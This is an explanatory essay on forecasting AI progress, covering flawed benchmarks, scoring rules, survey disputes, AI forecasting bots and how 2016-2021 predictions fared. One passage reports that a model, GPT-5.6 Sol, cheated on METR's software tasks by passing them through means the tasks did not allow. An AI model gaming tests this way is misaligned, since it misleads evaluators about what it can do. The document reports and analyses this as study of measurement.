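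SWE-bench Verified had worse flaws. It consists of 500 bugs and feature requests from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's fix works. It was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it after an audit. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that could reject a correct solution. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

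Bad tests lower scores, while memorised solutions raise them. The audit implies at least 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a model that always wrote correct code but had never seen the expected answers might not score far above 84%. Read literally, the question "Will a model score 90% on SWE-bench Verified before 2027?" resolves Yes as soon as a leaderboard shows 90%. If the question is about whether a model can solve 90% of the problems by its own work, a score of 90% is almost a reason to resolve No, because the model may have needed to remember details that it couldn't have worked out. If the question depends on companies' own reports, the highest reported score may be too low because OpenAI no longer publishes one.

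A new version of a test sometimes makes it unclear which version a question refers to. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) opened when there was only one ARC benchmark, and its title doesn't give a version. o3 scored 87.5% within three months, and ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months after that, but the question was still open in November 2025.

On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize changed the scoring instead. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline, level by level, and the penalty for wasted actions is quadratic. If h is the baseline and a the number of actions the system used, the score for a completed level is

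(h/a)², up to a cap.

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. At first the baseline was the second-best human player's action count on each level, and the cap was 100%. One trader on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* finished a game in 469 actions, against a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6%. The cap gave no extra credit for levels finished in fewer actions than the baseline, while the penalty lowered the score on levels that took more.

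In April 2026 ARC Prize made the median player the baseline and raised the cap to 115%. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was annoyed because people had traded on the old rules. He would have preferred to keep those rules, but ARC Prize doesn't publish the private results needed to recalculate the scores, so he adopted the new rules. The change made little difference, adding only about half a percentage point.

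### Several scores for one model

Five months later, the choice of test set-up changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also compresses long histories. The higher score cost $19,000 and the lower one $26,000, so only the higher score would have counted under a question with a $20,000 cost limit.

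"Will a model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" resolves No with the Standard set-up and Yes with the Provider Adapter. The Standard set-up is better for comparisons because it treats every company's model alike, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers can use the product. OpenAI had complained about the Standard set-up before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of the same two settings, retained reasoning and compression, on the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

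Comparing scores across the two set-ups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score, 62.7%. A question about how many points the record would rise between those two models would have had an answer of 55 or 92, depending on which Astra score was used.

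The Manifold market on human scores is even harder to settle. It resolves Yes if ARC Prize finds that a model has at least matched "the human baseline". Traders had established that this baseline was 100%, so a score of 99.9% falls just short. But ARC Prize also wrote that Astra surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency, having used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Someone holding Yes could argue that this statement meets the criteria almost word for word.

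METR's measurements of time horizons caused a different kind of trouble. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR gives a model many software tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results, roughly

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

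For GPT-5.6 Sol the curve depended on what one did about cheating, meaning runs in which the model got a passing result by means that the task didn't allow. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
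| Leave the runs out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

A question on whether METR would measure a time horizon of more than 24 hours for Sol resolves No under METR's usual rule, which counts runs where the model cheated as failures and gives 11.3 hours. It resolves Yes if those runs count as successes. A strict judge could also decide that no measurement existed, because METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. The usual rule seems the best choice, because METR applied it to earlier models too, and a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the task. However, 11.3 hours may be too low, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

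Forecasters tend to treat METR as independent, and it is more independent than a company reporting on itself. But METR disclosed in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. Anyone writing a question that relies solely on one organisation's reports should at least check who can delay or edit them.

### The ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 have another defect as subjects for forecasts. They are now saturated, meaning that the best model gets nearly everything right. If three people had forecast a top score of 40%, 70% and 90% on Tier 4, a result of 98% shows that all three were too low, but not by how much they underestimated AI, because a far more capable model would also have scored about 98%. Someone who forecasts 90% can never be more than ten points too low, however fast AI improves.

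The ARC-AGI-2 question is close to this point. Between March and October the median rose by 5.1 points, which cut the expected share of unsolved puzzles by more than half, from 8.6% to 3.5%. But the last few points may reflect the test's design more than the models' ability. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, notes that ARC Prize deliberately left some puzzles ambiguous, so a solver can find a sensible rule and still get the answer wrong. It also puts the typical person's score at around 50%. ARC Prize says humans score 100%, but this means only that at least two people solved each puzzle, so a model can outscore most people long before it reaches 100%.

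Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but they are measured on tasks of limited length. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Beyond that length, a few runs can shift the curve substantially, which is why the upper end of the interval for Sol reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

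A question's scale can also limit forecasts unintentionally. The scale for Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) stopped at 30%. Forecasters gave an 8.7% chance to scores above that, but could not say whether they meant 31% or 80%.

One remedy for a benchmark's upper limit is to ask when a score will be reached instead of how high scores will go. A forecast that ARC-AGI-3 would reach 50% in mid-2028 was wrong by nearly two years, which is more useful to know than an error in points when scores have no room left to rise. The question's author has to choose the threshold in advance, though, and learns little if it is too easy. Another remedy is to ask about something without an upper limit, such as revenue.

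### What is easy to settle and what people want to know

A benchmark, such as a set of coloured-grid puzzles, is useful to most people only so far as it helps them judge whether AI will take over their work, speed up science or become dangerous.

The yearly survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, tries to cover a wider range of measures. The AI Futures Project helps to design it, and the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes four kinds of question for that year: benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, "uplift" (how much AI speeds up people's work) and public opinion. Participants can skip any question. In the 2025 round, 413 people took part. The organisers also ranked people who answered before the announcement of o3 separately from those who answered after it, because the later group had seen important evidence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided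 how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

The four kinds get harder to settle as they get closer to what people want to know. A benchmark score is usually a number on a web page. Companies often report revenue as an annualised figure, the latest month multiplied by twelve. If a company grows by 10% a month, that figure is 60% higher than its revenue over the past year, so the question writer has to specify which figure counts. To measure uplift, somebody has to compare the same kind of work with and without AI, or ask workers to guess how long a job would have taken them without it. Opinion polls are easy to read, but the answers depend on how the pollster words the questions and on what else is in the news.

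The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 round of its LEAP panel. The questions included the share of new staff at 15 large technology companies with a year's experience or less (then about 7%), the value of leading AI companies per employee, and the capacity of very large data centres. All of these can be measured, but AI is only one of the things that affect them. Some panelists thought AI would keep junior hiring low, and others pointed to the wider economy. A high value per employee might mean that a few people with AI can do the work of thousands, or that investors are too optimistic.

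The same round included a question about scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose problem set changes over time. This question was fragile too, though less obviously than the hiring question. A reader pointed out that the set in use had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon solved five.

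Questions about everyday events are often harder to word than questions about benchmarks. One reader of Astral Codex Ten put the chance of an AI-created song in the charts at 5% to 80%, depending on whether a human was allowed to write the words or arrange the music. Another reader regretted that Metaculus had annulled a 2025 question about an AI placing an order at Starbucks.

Accurate benchmark forecasts are not enough to show whose view of AGI to trust. The survey's 2025 participants had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and as a group they were about right on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project remarks that this would "naively" put the world roughly on track for 2030. That inference works only if high scores on these tests lead to that kind of AI on the schedule the forecasters have in mind.

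Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it explains that someone can expect human-level AI much later without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks measure little of what is still missing. Epoch sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median arrival date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. The two could agree on every benchmark score for 2026 and still disagree just as much about when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, participants whose median was 2030 or earlier and those whose median was later forecast about equally accurately.

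## How forecasts are collected, combined and scored

To compare the accuracy of two groups of forecasters, researchers have to combine each group's answers into one forecast and then compare it with what happened. Both steps involve choices that can shift a published AGI date or make a poor forecaster look good.

### From many forecasts to one number

Metaculus calculates its community prediction like this:

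1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person.
2. It numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (n).
3. It gives forecast number k a weight proportional to e^√k, so newer forecasts count for more.
4. For a yes/no question, it takes the weighted median, the probability with half of the weight on either side. For a number or a date, it combines everyone's distributions into one, using the same weights.

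Metaculus excludes bots from its combined forecast by default, and hides that forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first forecasts don't influence later ones. A forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it or changes the setting, so on a question open for 50 years it can stand for five years.

The weighting strongly favours recent forecasts. With 1,900 current forecasts, the newest counts twice as much as the one 60 places behind it, and the latest 60 hold about half the total weight. A few dozen people who update their forecasts after a model release can therefore move the AGI date suddenly.

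The combined forecast can also change when nobody changes their mind. In an example on the site, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person in the middle withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

A median protects the result from people who enter absurd numbers, but it also limits the influence of people who know a lot. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether wouldn't collapse in 2021, and complained that the site offered no way to back this view with a large bet.

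Metaculus used to publish a second number, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with better records. It was also "extremised", which means moved away from 50%. Extremising can help because people often have different evidence. If several of them independently reach 70%, their combined evidence may justify 80% or more.

The more elaborate Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, their Brier scores were 0.107 and 0.108. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports scores of 0.122 and 0.127 over all questions and times. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. Using only a few top forecasters doesn't seem to help either. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared small groups of top Metaculus forecasters with the whole crowd, and the small groups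 almost always did worse.

A prediction market combines opinions through trading rather than a formula. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain by buying at 60 cents, and her purchases push the price up. Traders who think the price is too high push it down by selling. The market therefore weights opinions by the money behind them, so confident traders and rich traders have more influence.

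LEAP reports the median of its panelists' answers, weighting each panelist equally. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, which included 339 experts. The superforecasters qualified through their forecasting records, without being tested on their knowledge of AI. Most had finished in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others qualified by their accuracy on Good Judgment Open.

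A panel median can hide wide disagreement. LEAP asked experts how likely it was that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less.

### Scoring yes/no forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. If pᵢ is the probability that someone gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then over N questions

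Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company release its model by June? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will the model pass the test by December? | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Will any country ban it this year? | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared gaps sum to 0.41, so the score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The one bad forecast accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total, so a score on three questions is weak evidence of anyone's ability.

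Squaring the gap may seem an odd choice, but simpler rules can reward dishonesty. Suppose forecasters earned the probability they had given to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the problem with a fair die. Someone who honestly gives a six a 17% chance earns 0.72 points per roll on average, while someone who says 5% earns 0.80. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p but reports q expects a score of

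p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It punishes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between being wrong at 99% and being wrong at 99.9%. The site converts the logarithm into a Baseline score, which compares the forecaster with someone who thinks all outcomes equally likely, and a Peer score, which compares her with the other forecasters on the question.

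People also change their forecasts while a question is open, so tournaments often average the Brier score over all the days when people could forecast. Murmann and Beisemann et al. object that this ignores timing, because a correct forecast made months ahead counts no more per day than one made the day before the answer is known.

### Calibration and base rates

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. She is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gave roughly a 70% chance happened, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gave.

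Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose 10 of 20 events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time and is perfectly calibrated. Another says 80% for ten of the events, eight of which happen, and 20% for the other ten, two of which happen. She is perfectly calibrated too, but her forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Her Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.25 because lower scores are better.

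A standard formula divides the score into these parts. If b is the base rate, here the share of questions that resolve Yes, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b).

"Resolution" in this formula measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. In the example, the first forecaster has a resolution of zero and the second has 0.09.

The last term, b(1 − b), depends only on the questions. It is the score of someone who forecasts the base rate, b, on every question. If half of the questions resolve Yes, that score is 0.25, but if only one in ten does, it is 0.09. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be excellent on the first set of questions, but on the second it would be worse than the score from always forecasting 10%.

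According to *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, almost all of the site's yes/no questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. If a set includes many unlikely events, a forecaster can score well by always expecting nothing to happen. Question writers also influence the base rate for AI questions by choosing the threshold. A fair comparison therefore needs forecasters who answered the same questions at about the same time, or at least a reference forecast for the same set.

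### Scoring numbers and dates

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to numbers and dates. It treats a date forecast as a yes/no forecast for every possible deadline, takes the squared gap for each one, and adds them up. In the notation for date forecasts, where F(t) is the probability that the event happens by date t,

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt,

where H(t) is 0 before the event happens and 1 afterwards. Lower is better, and for a date forecast the result is in years.

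Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability of AGI's arrival evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2038, and AGI arrives at the start of 2030. Her CRPS is about 1.7 years. If a forecaster is certain of a single date, the CRPS is the error in that date, so someone who was sure of January 2033 gets 3 years, and someone who was sure of January 2031 gets 1 year, the best of the three scores. If AGI never arrives, the gap between forecast and outcome keeps adding to the score forever, so the scorer has to choose a final date in advance.

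Metaculus scores a date forecast by taking the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual date. It first adds a small, uniform amount of probability across the whole range so that nobody gets an infinitely bad score. Under this rule, probability placed one month from the actual date earns no more than probability placed ten years away. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Metaculus doesn't use, gives credit for near misses. This makes more sense for AGI, since few readers would care about an error of a month.

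### Why ten-year AI questions are hard to score

People learn to forecast partly by finding out that they were wrong. Someone who forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2036 may not find out for ten years, and by then she could have changed her method or given up forecasting. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, which gives feedback quickly. But if those forecasters all make the same mistake, this method gives the best score to whoever best predicts that mistake.

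A question with a deadline, such as "Will AGI arrive before 2037?", can resolve Yes at any time before the deadline but can't resolve No until then. If forecasters earned points only for the days before a question resolved, they could score better by forecasting nearly 100% at first, when the question could only resolve Yes, and lowering their forecasts towards the end.

Metaculus prevents this by giving everyone zero points for the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Suppose a forecaster says 90% from the start of a ten-year question, and the event happens after one year. Her forecast earns a Baseline score of +85 for that year, but her final score is 8.5 because it is averaged over all ten years and the other nine count as zeros.

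Early resolutions can also distort a track record. Suppose somebody in 2030 collects all the resolved questions on whether an AI milestone would happen before 2037. All of them will have resolved Yes, because questions that will resolve No stay open until the deadline. Forecasters who always expect fast progress will therefore look more accurate than they are. Counting only questions whose original deadline has passed avoids this.

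Even a long list of properly resolved questions can contain little evidence. If AI improves faster than people expected, scores on mathematics, coding and science tests will probably all come in high together, and an optimist will be right about all of them for one reason. If each pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is between four and five. At 0.5 it is about two. Nobody knows the right value for AI questions, and it surely differs from one pair to another, but even modest correlations have a large effect.

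The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 resolved questions on several subjects, from AI to pandemics. This variety probably makes the full set better evidence of forecasters' accuracy than 38 AI questions would be, but the AI questions among them are fewer and more closely related. Theory about forecasting contests often assumes that one event's outcome gives no information about another's. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) makes this assumption in showing how a contest can find the best forecaster as events accumulate. Metaculus makes a rough correction for correlation in its tournaments by giving less weight to highly correlated questions.

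### Money tied up for ten years

On markets, long deadlines distort the forecast itself. Take a contract that pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and suppose the probability is 60%. A buyer who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay at most

$0.60 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $0.41.

A reader who took that price for a probability would be almost 20 points too low.

People betting on No have the same problem, however. Their side has a 40% chance of paying, so it is worth only 27 cents today. The two sides together must put up the full dollar that the winner will receive, but their bets are worth only 68 cents (41 plus 27). Two people who agree on the probability will therefore not trade. At 4% interest over ten years, the buyer of Yes must think AGI at least 48 percentage points more likely than the buyer of No does. Only people who disagree this much will trade, and the price could be far from what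 a typical trader believes.

Interest on open positions can make up for locking money in a long-dated contract if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere. Kalshi began paying interest on positions as well as on idle cash in 2024, and Polymarket later introduced a yearly reward of 4% for holding positions in selected long-dated markets. But exchanges can lower or end these payments, so someone who buys a ten-year contract today can't count on receiving them until 2036. Manifold's play money can't earn interest in a bank, but a trader who locks it up for ten years can't use it for other bets. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so they face neither problem.

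### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Critics of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 objected to the scenarios. They also objected that the institute had presented an expected 23% share of the panel's votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

There was no "none of these" option, and even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. Bouchard also pointed out that even on Metaculus, where users tend to expect fast progress, the median forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected much less progress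 than the slow scenario still had to choose it, and others may have taken the label "slow" to mean that this was the least they should expect.

One LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought this scenario had already happened. METR has since measured a time horizon of more than eight hours on software tasks, which makes the coding part look far more plausible than Bouchard thought. But freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and the measurement doesn't cover robots. Adding a fourth option for less progress than the slow scenario would have taken the panelists little time.

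The reporting error is more serious. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the institute had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked for a share, but a footnote in the report described the question as being about the most common choice, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

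An example close to titotal's shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects,

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

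Conversely, if everyone shared her view of the panel and followed the scoring rule, an answer of 23% would mean that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, so nobody can now recover what the panel believed. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said that he had misread the question.

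The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a forecast of the panel's vote can still be right or wrong. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this question had no large effect on them. titotal accepts that the other findings stand, but notes that only a few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general.

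titotal's proposed remedy is to ask people directly how likely each scenario is, and then to ask separately what the panel will say. This seems right. The first answer would tell readers what experts believe, and the second would give the institute something to score.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in many of these tournaments. A typical AI forecaster is a program built around one or more large language models. It searches the news, looks for base rates, makes several separate forecasts and combines them. It often then adjusts the result to correct the model's usual over- or underconfidence. People use the same methods, but the program can apply them to hundreds of questions a day.

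On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the cup had hundreds of entrants and included questions on the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

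This was a big change from earlier cups. In the spring of 2026, a simpler bot that Metaculus ran came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which put it in the lower half.

ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a more direct comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. A program generates half of its yes/no questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Hindustan Times reports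 that a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested that AI had already caught up.

Metaculus' own comparisons are less favourable to AI. In four quarterly tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, it set a team of the best bots against a team of "Pros", forecasters it pays because of their strong records. The bots' average scores relative to the Pros were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 points per question, so the gap didn't close. In May 2026 the Pros were still ahead of every individual bot on the site's leaderboard, and a straight-line projection showed the bots overtaking them around June 2027.

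These results are compatible. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and luck has a large effect on the result of a single cup. A team of Pros is also harder to beat than one Pro, because combining forecasts removes some individual errors. Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but may still be behind the best teams.

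None of these tests covers ten-year questions. The cup lasts about four months and rewards forecasters who get close to the right answer early and stay there. That suits a program that can read the news all day and revise every forecast within minutes. Constant reading and quick updates help much less with the question of AGI by 2036, where people who have read the same news disagree about how far rising test scores lead to general ability.

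Developers also improve their bots by practising on old questions with a stored copy of the web from the day each question opened. This works only if the model didn't learn the answer in training, and telling it to pretend not to know isn't reliable. To practise a ten-year forecast from 2016, a developer would need a model that had learned from nothing written since. Such a model would be much weaker than current ones, so its results would be a poor guide to how well they forecast. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge on forecasts that span years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

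## How forecasts made between 2016 and 2021 turned out

Researchers have scored several large sets of AI forecasts from 2016 to 2021, mostly on questions that closed before or soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The scores show how well people foresaw the rise of language models. They are weaker evidence about today's forecasters, who have more information and whose benchmark predictions for 2025 were about right, according to Epoch AI.

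### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various things, and 352 of them replied. The survey included 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

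Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the median answers six and a half years later. Because a laboratory might need a year to do a feasible task, he used the experts' forecasts for five and a half years. They had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to happen in that time, and he judged that ten had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The experts' Brier score was 0.19.

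Within days, a reader persuaded Levermore to change two verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21 in his revised edition. He had counted StarCraft as won, but DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players, not the very best. He had also counted explaining one's moves in a computer game as not yet done, then found that ChatGPT could do it. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, since a 50% forecast has a squared gap of 0.25 whatever the outcome. The whole increase came from the other task, which his method treated as a 10% forecast.

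In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore calculated that counting the high-school essay as done would raise the score again, to 0.24. Readers also disagreed about translation, transcription and writing Python code. The Python task was meant for a system given only a description of a sorted list and some examples, but language models had been trained on many sorting programs.

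These verdicts matter because the experts scored close to a simple baseline. They beat the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. But ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so giving every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. The experts did better than that in the first edition and equally well in the second. They would have done worse if the essay had counted. They predicted the number of tasks well, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which ones would come first.

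Levermore judges the experts more favourably on this point. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over many shuffles would be about 0.27. The experts had some idea of which tasks were easier, but only enough to offset the risk of giving different tasks different probabilities.

He also tested whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, by multiplying or dividing all their dates by the same factor:

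| Forecasts | Brier score, first edition | Brier score, revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The actual forecasts beat every shifted version, which suggests that the experts had no strong lean in either direction. But the table probably makes the forecasts look more precise than they were. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the experts had stated, so a task with a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. Thirteen of the 32 tasks had their 10% point at exactly five years. Delaying the forecasts by even a fifth moves those points past the cut-off of five and a half years, so the scores depend partly on the experts' preference for round numbers.

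Levermore also cautions that his verdicts were partly subjective and that he could count only what laboratories had made public. That standard is stricter than the survey's, which asked what a laboratory could do if it tried. In the clearest case, the experts gave AI a 90% chance of winning at Angry Birds within six years, and it hadn't, probably because no major laboratory had made a serious attempt. He adds that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to longer forecasts.

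In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey separately, comparing each outcome with the experts' median date. Six tasks came earlier than the median and six came later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range.

Alexander was impressed until he looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts repeated the questions word for word. The new respondents did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019. In the six years between the surveys, the expected date for the median task had moved three years later. Alexander suspects that researchers tend to pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. Those numbers happened to be about right in 2016. The answers support his suspicion, since 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten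 years.

### Metaculus' questions up to 2021

The first broad review of Metaculus' record on AI questions dates from July 2021, when 64 of them had resolved. It used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's duration, before the answer became nearly certain.

Sixteen of these questions asked for a number. AI moved faster than the crowd expected on eight of them and slower on the other eight, so the forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction. But the crowd's ranges were far too narrow. Only two answers fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would get two or fewer about once in 500 times.

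Both answers inside the range were counts of research papers on a topic, which people can predict fairly well by extending a trend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) noticed something similar in his own AI predictions. He scored 0.22 overall and did best on subjects he knew and where he could extrapolate from numbers. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a vague sense that a field was "hot".

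Another 41 questions asked whether some development would happen within a year. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203. Its forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. The chance of so few would be 2.5% if the questions were independent, but they weren't, since one slow year for AI can affect many of them. A forecaster who knew the base rate in advance and gave every development a 27% chance would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd.

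The remaining seven resolved questions asked for a date, and six of the events came earlier than the crowd's median. This is weak evidence that the crowd's forecasts were too late, because questions about early events resolve first. Among all 41 date questions, including those still open, the crowd had given five at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the review, and two of those five had resolved. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes the review's evidence that the crowd expected too much progress as weak and inconclusive, which seems fair.

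### The tournament with prize money

Prieto's own study covers 111 questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Their time horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. He scored the Metaculus Prediction, a combined forecast that gave more weight to people with good records, as it stood when each question closed.

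The forecasters did only slightly better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The average for all of Metaculus' number and date questions was 2.17. About 30% of the tournament forecasts were worse than an even spread, despite the prize money. Prieto can't tell whether the questions were harder or the forecasters took less care.

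He found no lean when he pooled all the questions. When he separated them by subject, he found two errors in opposite directions:

- Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks.
- They expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They may also have expected slightly too much of economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but that difference could be chance.

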